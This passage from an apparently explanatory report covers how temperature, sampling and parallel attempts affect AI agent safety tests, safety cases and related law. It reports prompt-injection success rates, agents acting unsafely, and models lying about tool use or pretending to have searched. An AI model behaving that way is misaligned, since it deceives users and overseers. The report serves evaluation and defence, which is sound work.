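| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 12,800 | 139 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 1,100 | 190 seconds |

BOA found unsafe runs on some prompts that had been labelled safe under greedy decoding. On the prompts where all four models were safe under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88. Over the whole set, Qwen2.5 32B averaged 0.53 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.52. Those overall averages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues deliberately included prompts on which some or all of the models had failed. The mix of prompts is also unclear, because their rule of selecting six prompts from each of eight risk categories gives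 48 prompts, but the set has 72.

The score can show whether a defence works. On seven cases in which outside text tried to redirect the agent, a specific instruction not to trust such text raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 0.40 to 0.83, while a more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. Seven cases are too few to settle which defence is better, but a greedy test with one safe or unsafe label per case would have provided even less information.

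### What BOA can miss

BOA needs the probabilities of the tokens it explores. Developers can get these for their own models, and anyone can get them for an open-weight model, but GPT-6.2 customers can't.

The likelihood budget can also exclude common behaviour. Suppose an agent gives one safe reply half the time and otherwise takes an unsafe action, which it can word in 500 ways, each with a probability of 0.1%. The average probability L_n is about 0.25, almost entirely from the safe reply. With ε at 0.01, the threshold is 0.25%, so all 500 unsafe versions fall below it. The agent gets a perfect safety score while acting unsafely in half of its runs. This is an extreme case, but agents can phrase the same action in many ways. A tester should therefore try several values of ε and compare the score with the rate in ordinary samples.

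The judge can also introduce errors, for the same reason that a scorer can mislead best-of-n selection. BOA steers its search towards branches that the judge rates as unsafe, including those it rates wrongly. If a judge mislabels 1% of safe runs, a search through 100 independent safe runs has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. BOA returns the runs it finds, so people can check them.

BOA counts a malformed tool call as safe because the call never executes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the scores of weaker models, but note that Llama 3.1 8B still scored lowest. The rule makes sense for measuring immediate harm, but an operator who later installs a more forgiving parser may turn some of those failed calls into real actions. Reporting malformed calls as a separate category would keep them from inflating safety scores.

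Time limits also restrict what BOA can prove. In principle, it can prove that no unsafe run exists within the budget, if the judge is right and the search covers everything. But the 1,100 tokens per prompt for Llama 3.1 70B amount to only a few turns of text, far too little for such a proof. The method also treats the environment's responses as fixed, although a live website's responses can change.

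### Sampling, reweighting and extrapolation

Lin and colleagues did not report a comparison between BOA and repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, although they reported that for most models BOA used as many tokens as 10 to 20 samples. Ordinary sampling would work well for moderate risks. If a prompt has a 12% chance of an unsafe run, 20 samples will include at least one 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will include one only 2% of the time, so a search should have the advantage. Sampling is also useful because it works on hosted models, tests the whole deployed configuration and gives a failure rate with a known margin of error.

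Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, then samples from that version. It weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version produces harmful outputs 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times as likely there as in the original, the estimated rate for the original is 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000.

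The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about that size. 500 draws with plain sampling would contain no harmful output 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. It is probably also harder to use on long agent runs, because the weight is a product over all the tokens and can vary enormously from one run to the next.

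In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated across prompts instead. For each prompt, they estimated the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably as the set gets larger, so a developer can measure the trend in a small test and extend it to more prompts. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

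A forecast of this kind assumes that the trend continues and that future prompts resemble the ones in the test. Elicitation probabilities also depend on the decoding settings, so a forecast made at one temperature doesn't apply at another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of extreme resource use in ten open-weight and two frontier models. The estimates varied substantially with both the prompts and the model, so an assessor should ask where the prompts came from before trusting a figure of one in a million.

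| Method | Access needed | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Ordinary use of the agent | Failure rate with a confidence limit | Needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above 0.1% |
| BOA | Token probabilities and a resettable environment | Examples of unsafe runs and a safety score | Ignores runs below the likelihood budget |
| Importance sampling | Model internals | Estimate of a rare failure rate for one prompt | Weights can become unstable in long runs |
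| Extrapolation across prompts | Elicitation probability of each test prompt | Forecast for a larger number of queries | Fails if the trend or the mix of prompts changes |

None of these figures puts an upper limit on the risk from someone who is trying to make the agent fail, because such a person can send requests unlike ordinary traffic and keep trying until one succeeds. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting repeated attempts and checking the logs for them, but has to test resistance to deliberate attacks separately.

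## Matching the test to the deployed configuration

The right decoding settings for a safety test depend on what the test is meant to measure. A capability test measures what a system can do at its best, so it should use the strongest settings someone could plausibly use. A propensity test measures how often a system does something in ordinary use, so it should use the deployment's settings and traffic.

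### One agent, two purposes

The software-repair results for DeepSWE-preview, described earlier, show how much the measured success rate can vary with temperature and the number of attempts. At a temperature of 1, it solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, against 19.2% per attempt at temperature 0. If the tasks had been break-ins, an attacker who could see whether each attempt worked would need only one success. The 52.9% figure would then be the better measure of capability, though it would still be too low for an attacker who could try fifty times. The 34.4% figure is the better estimate of how often a single ordinary run succeeds. The 19.2% figure is relevant only if the operator runs the agent at temperature 0.

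A determined person can also use more than one model. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 136 tasks in setting up software systems. The best model completed 75.0% of the tasks, but 92.6% were completed by at least one of the seven. On 25 of the tasks, an engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 completed 23, while the model alone completed 18. A capability test that leaves out human help and other models can therefore substantially underestimate what people can do with the system.

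OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures resistance to repeated attacks in one jailbreak test, which gives an adaptive attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, the card instead reports the defence's average success rate per query, which is 99.79%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would get through at least once 19% of the time.

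OpenAI also warns that error rates on its most challenging prompts don't represent average traffic. It chose those prompts because earlier models handled them badly, and it tests the model without the safeguards used in deployment. The error rates are useful for comparing models, but multiplying them by the number of users would not give a valid estimate of harm.

### Four ways to test the wrong configuration

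Some tests use greedy decoding for agents that people run with sampling. Agent-SafetyBench's usual method is one example, and the BOA search described earlier found unsafe runs on prompts that had passed it.

Other tests use settings assumed to be standard. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in conversations with simulated children. It reports using a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 throughout to mirror standard deployment settings. But one of the models, GPT-5, rejects both parameters, so it probably ran at its own defaults. GPT-5 scored 0.777 for safety and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.762, a statistically significant difference that may partly reflect different settings.

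El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the European Union's AI Act requires model evaluation under standardised protocols but gives little guidance on what that involves. They count inference settings among the things an agent evaluation measures, along with prompt formats and the execution context.

A tester can avoid a false standard by sending no sampling values, as Ding and colleagues did. This makes sense for models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, for which Google ignores the values anyway. The tester then has to record the provider's documented defaults on the day of the test, because the requests don't contain them. The published *FDE-Bench* results combine 727 earlier runs with 225 later ones. If a provider had changed a default in between, the requests in both groups would have looked the same.

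Ding and colleagues also ran each model only once per task, which they note gives no estimate of variation between runs. Safety benchmarks do the same. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in office tasks and tested 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). They found unsafe behaviour in 68.0% of 6,560 runs, but tested each combination only once on each of the 328 cases. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs on a case has a 90% chance of passing that case in a single run.

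The benchmark still gives a good reason to test the whole configuration. No harness was safest for all five models. Among runs with evidence that the agent encountered or resisted the attack, or behaved unsafely, Qwen3.7-Plus was unsafe in 58% with one harness and 64% with another. Each case was run only once, so it is unclear how much of that 6-point difference would recur.

### Products that add parallel attempts

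A product can also run a model several times in parallel, then choose one result or combine them. OpenAI sells this as Pro and Google as Deep Think. A safety test of the ordinary model leaves out the extra attempts and the step that turns them into one answer.

OpenAI has mostly relied on tests of the ordinary model to assess its Pro versions. In 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card* described the Pro version as the GPT-5 thinking model with parallel compute. OpenAI judged the ordinary model's safety results to be strong proxies for the Pro version's and did not rerun those evaluations. It did test the Pro version on biology, where the ordinary model was already close to a risk threshold. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, updated in April 2026, keeps this approach, and OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

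The post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticised the release of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, arguing that neither had published safety evaluations of its own. A later addition said that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, and that Pro is probably software around the Thinking model. The post still calls for separate tests of Pro, because the complete system can do more in areas that matter for catastrophic risk. thezvi's commentary *GPT 5.5* is more relaxed and accepts tests of the Thinking model as a proxy in most cases.

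The proxy is reasonable for requests that the ordinary model refuses almost every time, but poor for borderline ones. If the model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time, only 1.6% of sets of 16 independent attempts will include a compliant one, so the selection step will rarely have a harmful response to select. If the model refuses 90% of the time, 81% of sets will include a compliant attempt, and the result will depend on the selection step, which the proxy test leaves out.

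The gap in capabilities varies in size. The Decoder's *OpenAI paper reveals three GPT-5.6 Pro models breaking with single top-tier strategy* gives pass rates on one benchmark of 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and 28.7% for standard Sol. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists scores of 84.6% for Deep Think and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Google comparison uses two versions of the underlying model, so parallel thinking may account for only part of the difference.

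Google published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* with its own evaluation section. A separate evaluation makes particular sense here because Google changed the training as well as the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google used new reinforcement learning methods to help the model use parallel lines of reasoning.

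Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports a physics benchmark score as pass@8 (at least one success in eight attempts) and a chemistry olympiad score as an average over eight runs. Only the average estimates what a user gets from a single request.

Outside testers may also be unable to test the system that produced a published result. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI had to use the Gemini app because Google offered no programming interface. The public model was a variation of the one that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the app gave it code execution and web search.

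When a product is closed, a tester can build a rough substitute. A comment on the post about Pro models suggests querying the ordinary model many times and asking a model to pick the best response. The tester can then compare the chosen responses with single responses to see whether extra attempts could matter for a given risk, though OpenAI's own selection step may behave differently.

### What a mismatch can cost

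The clearest measurement of a mismatch between test and deployment concerns conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one with a stated probability, such as 90%. The tester gives the model questions with known answers, records the probability the model assigns to each correct answer, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities meet. In deployment, the software keeps every answer whose probability meets the cutoff.

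Temperature changes the probabilities but not the cutoff. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the correct one scores 2 lower than the wrong one. At a temperature of 2, the correct answer has a 27% probability, so a 20% cutoff keeps it. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 1.8%, so the same cutoff removes it.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured this with eight small models. It combined four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 with three levels of numerical precision, set the cutoff under one combination, and applied it under another. The table shows how often the set contained the correct answer when the deployed model used 4-bit precision. The target was 90%.

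| Questions and deployed temperature | Settings matched | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, average of four temperatures | 90.1% | 84.2% | 71.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, 0.5 | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, 0.5 | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14, 0.5 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The model and the questions stayed the same, so the loss came from the settings. Most of the mismatched pairs differed in precision as well as temperature, so temperature alone didn't cause it. A fourth dataset, in which models choose functions to run on a phone, is the closest to an agent's work. On that dataset, the average mismatched pair stayed within a few points of the target, but the worst pair fell short for six of the eight models.

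These figures measure a guarantee about multiple-choice and classification answers, not unsafe actions. They matter for an agent that uses a set of possible answers to decide when to ask a person for help. If someone chooses the cutoff at a high temperature and then deploys the agent at a low one, the sets shrink, and an agent that asks only when several answers remain will ask too rarely.

When the settings are unknown, Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested finding a cutoff for every plausible configuration and using the most cautious one. This restored the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. A safety assessor who can't find out which of several settings a deployment uses can likewise test them all and rely on the worst result.

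### Simulating a deployment with real conversations

A propensity test needs realistic traffic as well as settings that match deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method of reusing conversations that people had with an earlier model.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
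2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

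| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Errors were usually much smaller, averaging a factor of 1.75 across models and categories.

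The simulation was good at predicting large changes. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's challenging prompts. It was less impressive when little changed. Overall, it did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, and it beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories.

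Using real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to detect. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to 5.4%.

A simulation is still likely to miss very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

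Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model produce the results of tool calls. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

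The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated. With all four aids, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance and up from 11.6%. This is strong evidence that the simulated runs look real, though the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge. OpenAI now uses simulation for new releases. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times as GPT-5.6 Sol.

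### Whether the simulation captures decoding settings

A simulation reproduces the deployed decoding settings only if it samples new responses the same way as in production. Williams and colleagues don't state a temperature or top-p, but they did check the process as a whole. They had GPT-5.4 write new responses in its own real conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in production. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any large difference had to come from the test environment.

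Most of the largest forecast errors came from that environment. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between their sampling pipeline and the production one, which they have since fixed. The mismatch may or may not have involved temperature or top-p.

This check can reveal a wrong setting that the tester can't see. For example, a company that builds an agent on GPT-6.2 can't read the temperature, but it can replay its own logged tasks and compare the results with its logs. The check only works for a model that is already in use, and it can't detect a higher flip rate with only one new response per conversation.

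OpenAI's main forecasts also exclude traffic from its programming interface, from enterprise customers and from its Codex coding product. They don't cover the agents that other companies build, so those companies need their own simulations. A company without logs can use public conversations instead, but the forecasts are less accurate. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues did not test whether public data works for agents.

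### A test plan with a budget

Suppose a company runs an email agent on its own servers at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The agent must not write to anyone outside the company without asking first. Before testing, the company decides it can tolerate a violation rate of at most 3%, because a person can usually correct such an email. It can do up to 8,000 runs in a sandbox that sends no real messages.

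| Part of the test | Tasks and repeats | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the test setup | 500 logged tasks, once each | 500 |
| Deployed setting | 1,000 typical tasks, three times each | 3,000 |
| Neighbouring settings | Four settings, 500 of the same tasks once each | 2,000 |
| Extremes that users can reach | 50 difficult tasks, 20 times each | 1,000 |
| Reserve for unclear results | Decided later | 1,500 |

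The setup check replays logged tasks and compares common behaviours, such as the number of tool calls and the share of refusals, because violations are too rare for 500 runs to show a difference reliably. Large laboratories need such checks too. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because the evaluation was misconfigured.

The deployed setting gets the most runs because it produces the main estimate. If none of the 3,000 runs had a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 0.1%, assuming the runs are independent. If violations occurred only on tasks that fail every time, the limit would be nearer 0.3%, because the test covers only 1,000 tasks.

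Neighbouring settings are those that a mistake or an update could plausibly cause. Here they could be temperatures of 0.4 and 1.0, a top-p of 1, and temperature and top-p applied in the reverse order. Changing one setting at a time makes any difference in results easier to explain. For an agent on GPT-6.2, the neighbouring settings could be the next reasoning-effort levels up and down, a different gateway, and the model the company expects to move to.

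The extreme settings to test depend on what users can change. If the product lets them raise the temperature, choose a Pro mode or keep retrying, the company should do the same in testing and report the share of tasks with at least one violation. Twenty attempts per task will usually miss a violation that occurs in 1% of attempts. If users can change several of these settings, the company has to divide the 1,000 runs among them or add more runs.

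Testing the deployed configuration does not replace a capability test. To find out whether someone could use the agent for a dangerous task, the tester should run it at the highest useful effort, with many attempts and a good way of choosing among them, even if no ordinary customer uses it that way.

### When a difference matters

A difference between settings matters if it could take the violation rate past the limit that the company set in advance. The company can compare that limit with the 95% interval for each setting:

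- If the whole interval is below the limit, the setting passes.
- If the whole interval is above it, the setting fails, and the company must prevent the agent from running that way or add another safeguard.
- If the limit lies inside the interval, the result is unclear, and the company should use the reserve.

Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 60 of 3,000 runs at the deployed setting, or 2.0%. If the runs are independent, the interval is 1.6% to 2.6%, so the setting passes. At a temperature of 1, the agent breaks the rule in 20 of 500 runs, or 4.0%, with an interval of 2.6% to 6.1%. The company uses its reserved runs at that temperature and finds 66 violations in 1,500 new runs, or 4.4%. The interval is now 3.5% to 5.6%, so a temperature of 1 fails. The company should lock the temperature and set an alert for any change.

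The company chose that setting because its first result was bad, which may have been partly bad luck, so the second estimate uses only the new runs. Comparing four neighbouring settings with the deployed one at the usual 5% significance level gives a 19% chance that at least one will look different when none is, if the comparisons are independent.

Two settings can differ in safety even when a comparison finds no significant difference. If the true rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a test with 500 runs at the neighbouring setting would fail to detect the change about a quarter of the time. The rule therefore uses the interval for each setting.

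An irreversible action would need a much lower limit. At 0.1%, testing the four neighbouring configurations alone would require about 12,000 clean runs. Locking the settings and requiring a person's approval for that action usually takes less work.

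## Putting decoding settings into a safety case

A safety case that doesn't mention decoding settings relies on the assumption that they make no difference. The assumption may be true of a particular agent, but readers can't check it unless the author states it and gives a reason for it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Britain first introduced the method formally in 1965, for its nuclear industry. Engineers keep a case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

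A safety case starts with a main claim, which is divided into narrower ones until evidence can support each. An argument links the evidence to the claim. For the email agent described earlier, the claim might be that it rarely writes to outsiders without asking, and the evidence might be 3,000 test runs without a violation. The argument is the reason for expecting the deployed agent to behave as it did in those runs. If the tests ran at a temperature of 0 and the product runs at 0.7, the claim can be false even though the evidence is accurate.

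*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, argument, evidence and scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so showing that the developer used the best available tests isn't enough. The scope states the conditions under which the argument is valid. Decoding settings belong in the scope, and also in the argument if the tests used settings other than those in the scope.

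The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* covers systems that are safe because they can't do something harmful, such as carry out cyberattacks, so an inability argument needs a capability test. The institute has also shown that letting agents use more computing power in a test changes their measured capability, and best-of-n is one way to use that extra computing power. An argument that an agent rarely misbehaves needs a propensity test instead.

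The AI Security Institute lists several open problems for safety cases, including how to word the main claim and how far evaluation results generalise. A small part of the second problem is whether a result at one temperature holds at another, which a tester can settle by experiment on an open-weight model.

Developers already publish short arguments of this kind. For example, OpenAI explained why it did not repeat most safety tests on GPT-5's Pro version, so critics could dispute its reasoning.

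### Why decoding belongs in the case

The argument for including decoding settings has three steps:

1. A safety case makes a claim about a deployed system.
2. The behaviour of that system can depend on its decoding settings.
3. Test results therefore support the claim only if the tests used the deployed settings, or if the author shows that the difference doesn't matter.

The first step follows from the definition of a safety case. Lin and colleagues likewise ask how safe an agent is "under its deployed configuration", in which they include the decoding strategy along with the model, prompt and tools.

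The clearest evidence for the second step is the tenfold rise in DeepSeek V3.1's illegal trades. Another example comes from *DeepGuard* (2026), which describes a method for making models write safer code. It reports that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 11.77%. The test used one 8-billion-parameter model, so it shows that such effects exist but not how common they are.

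People are most likely to disagree about the third step, because it puts the burden of proof on the author of the safety case. The author should carry that burden because they are asking others to accept a risk and usually have access to the system that critics lack. The burden is also fairly light, since the author only has to state the settings and explain why the evidence applies to them. A sceptic could argue that most differences in settings are harmless and that critics should have to show otherwise, which would be reasonable for a bug report but not for a safety case.

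### Five objections

A safety case should cover decoding even when temperature has no measurable effect, as with Claude 4 Sonnet in the insider-trading test, because that result applies only to the settings tested. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) varied the temperature of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a small open model, with top-p at 0.9. Up to a temperature of 1.0, between 3.0% and 4.1% of its answers on one safety benchmark were unsafe. Two greedy runs gave 3.0% and 3.9%, so changing the temperature made little more difference than repeating the test. At 1.3, the unsafe share rose to 8.3%. On a second benchmark, it was at most 6.4% up to 1.0 and 14.1% at 1.3. A safety case for this model could state in one sentence that temperature made no measurable difference up to 1.0 on these benchmarks, which would give operators an upper limit.

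Providers are also removing the sampling controls. Deployers who can't set them can instead record an assumption in the entry, for example that the provider still samples as it did on the dates of the tests, and a plan for noticing if that changes. They can also record how many candidates they draw and how they choose among them, since they still decide both.

A third objection is that wording can matter more than temperature. This is true for several of the models that Libert and colleagues tested, and it is a good reason to devote more of a test budget to varying prompts than to varying temperatures. Decoding settings still belong in the safety case because an operator can fix the temperature with one line of code, even though they can't control how users and websites phrase things. The system prompt belongs there too, since the operator can also fix it.

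Nobody can test every setting. Even four temperatures, three top-p values, three numbers of candidates and three levels of reasoning effort make 108 combinations, which would take 324,000 runs at 3,000 runs each. But a safety case has to cover only the settings that the deployer permits, and software can reject the rest. If the deployer permits a range, testing only its two ends could miss the worst setting, because DeepSeek V3.1's violations peaked in the middle.

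The last objection is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change any setting. The developer that releases the weights therefore can't rely on temperature as a safeguard, and has to assume that some users will choose the most dangerous settings, draw many candidates or retrain the model. The objection doesn't affect a company that runs such a model on its own servers, because its safety case covers only its own agent.

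### Fixed settings, a tested range or independent safeguards

A deployer can fix the exact settings, approve a tested range, or rely on safeguards that work at any setting.

Fixing the settings is the simplest option to argue for, because the agent is deployed with the same settings it was tested with. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that supervises a simulated distillation process. With reasoning off, its control error was close to zero at sampling temperatures up to 0.6. Performance fell sharply at 0.8 and became unstable at 1.0, although turning reasoning on fixed the instability. The researchers therefore set the temperature to 0.3 for that model, in source code that users can't change. They ran a second model at 1.0 with reasoning on, so a fixed value that suits one model may not suit its replacement.

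The choice of temperature should be based on tests rather than on a belief that low temperatures are safe. In preliminary experiments for *GPTNT* (2026), which tests agents that work together on a bomb-defusal game, models got stuck in loops of unproductive thoughts and actions at temperatures of 0.3 or below. A looping agent that can spend money or send messages could repeat a harmful action many times.

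A tested range gives operators some freedom in choosing settings. The OLMo results would support a temperature range from 0 to 1.0 for requests like those in the two benchmarks. They wouldn't support 1.2, because the rate changed somewhere between 1.0 and 1.3 and nobody tested the values in between. A range also depends on the other settings held constant during testing. The temperature sweep kept top-p at 0.9, so an operator who turned off top-p could not rely on its results.

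Safeguards outside the model, such as the approval check for the electricity-grid assistant, can make decoding settings much less important. The safety case for such a safeguard depends on how the software works and on evidence that the agent cannot bypass it. If another language model does the checking, the safety case should also cover that model's decoding settings.

Most agents need a combination. For actions that nobody can undo, the deployer should use a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's decoding settings. A tested range of settings is usually enough for mistakes people can correct. Fixed settings make the most sense when a small change in settings sharply changes the agent's behaviour, as it did for the distillation agent.

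### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to a small number of providers.

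Companies that sign the chapter make several commitments about test conditions:

- They match the expected use of the model in their evaluations, for example by giving it equivalent software and tools.
- They also match the methods that people misusing the model could apply to get the most out of it.
- They explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.
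- They describe how they ran each relevant evaluation and compare the scores across evaluation settings.
- They update the report if they have reason to think that something has materially undermined the explanation, such as a material change in capabilities caused by more computing power at inference.

Some of these commitments can cover temperature, top-p and the number of candidates, although the chapter doesn't name them. If a provider switched its own product from one answer to best-of-8, each answer would take about eight times as much computing power to generate. If the switch materially changed what the model could do and undermined the explanation, the provider would have to finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. Changing the temperature takes no extra computing power, so it would probably matter only if it materially changed the model's behaviour.

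Samwald and colleagues also limit the chapter to models, rather than the systems companies build with them. Providers should still consider the surrounding software and the computing power available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need new disclosures. They must also summarise their risk assessments and the results before or when they deploy a new model. The required contents of the framework and the summaries don't include sampling settings or other test conditions. Developers describe their own criteria for a substantial modification, so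 one could decide that a new selection method counts.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. A developer might break that rule if it knowingly presented results from a safer configuration as evidence about the one it sold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists nearly the same required contents as California's law and also omits sampling settings. Unlike California's law, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item.

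The European chapter and the California and New York laws don't apply to a company that builds a purchasing agent on someone else's model, unless the company also develops a model that they cover. The California and New York laws also define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far more harm than an agent would cause by ordering the wrong printer paper.

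### What official guidance advises

Guidance on evaluations deals with sampling settings more directly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It advises outside evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, and to record the reasoning effort, the provider and any known details of how the provider serves the model.

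The guidance also covers selection. It advises evaluators to choose and report the measure that fits their purpose, because pass@k, a majority vote and an average over attempts measure different things. A safety case for an agent mostly relies on agent tests, propensity tests and tests of safeguards. The guidance leaves all three out of its scope, although it says that its practices also apply to many agent tests.

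The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as a set of voluntary practices for companies that deploy AI, as well as developers and outside evaluators. The international network refers readers to the draft for more detail on inference settings.

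Researchers at Princeton University wrote in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they run each task five times themselves. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes as well as average accuracy.

In August 2026, NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, to help organisations design their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) lists agents among the systems the draft covers. A deployer can use this guidance to decide what to record, but neither the two NIST drafts nor the international document is binding.

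### An entry for a purchasing agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that orders supplies for its warehouses. Staff send requests as ordinary messages, and the agent finds the items and orders them. It uses an open-weight model on the company's own servers and completes 400 runs a day.

The main risk is that the agent orders something nobody requested. The company can usually return the goods, so it can tolerate two such orders a day. It therefore sets a limit of 0.5% of runs. A separate payment service, which the agent can't change, limits the cost of each mistake.

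| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim about behaviour | In ordinary use, at most 0.5% of runs end in an order that nobody requested |
| Claim about safeguards | Without a buyer's approval, a run can place only one order, of up to $2,000, with a supplier on the approved list |
| Permitted settings | Temperature 0.4 to 0.8, normally 0.6; top-p 0.95, applied after temperature; one candidate; no voting |
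| Who can change them | The lead engineer within these limits; the safety manager beyond them, after a re-test; users not at all |
| Who can change payment limits | The finance department only |
| Changes that require a full re-test | Model, numerical precision, top-p, number of candidates, scorer, voting rule, system prompt, tools or a new kind of request |
| Changes that require a setup check | Engine version or hardware; the company replays 500 logged requests and runs a full re-test if behaviour differs |
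| Monitoring | Settings in every request; weekly count of unrequested orders, with an alarm at 12 |

The company tested the behaviour claim in a sandbox, using a different logged request for each run at a given temperature.

| Temperature | Runs | Unrequested orders | Rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.02–0.29% | Passes |
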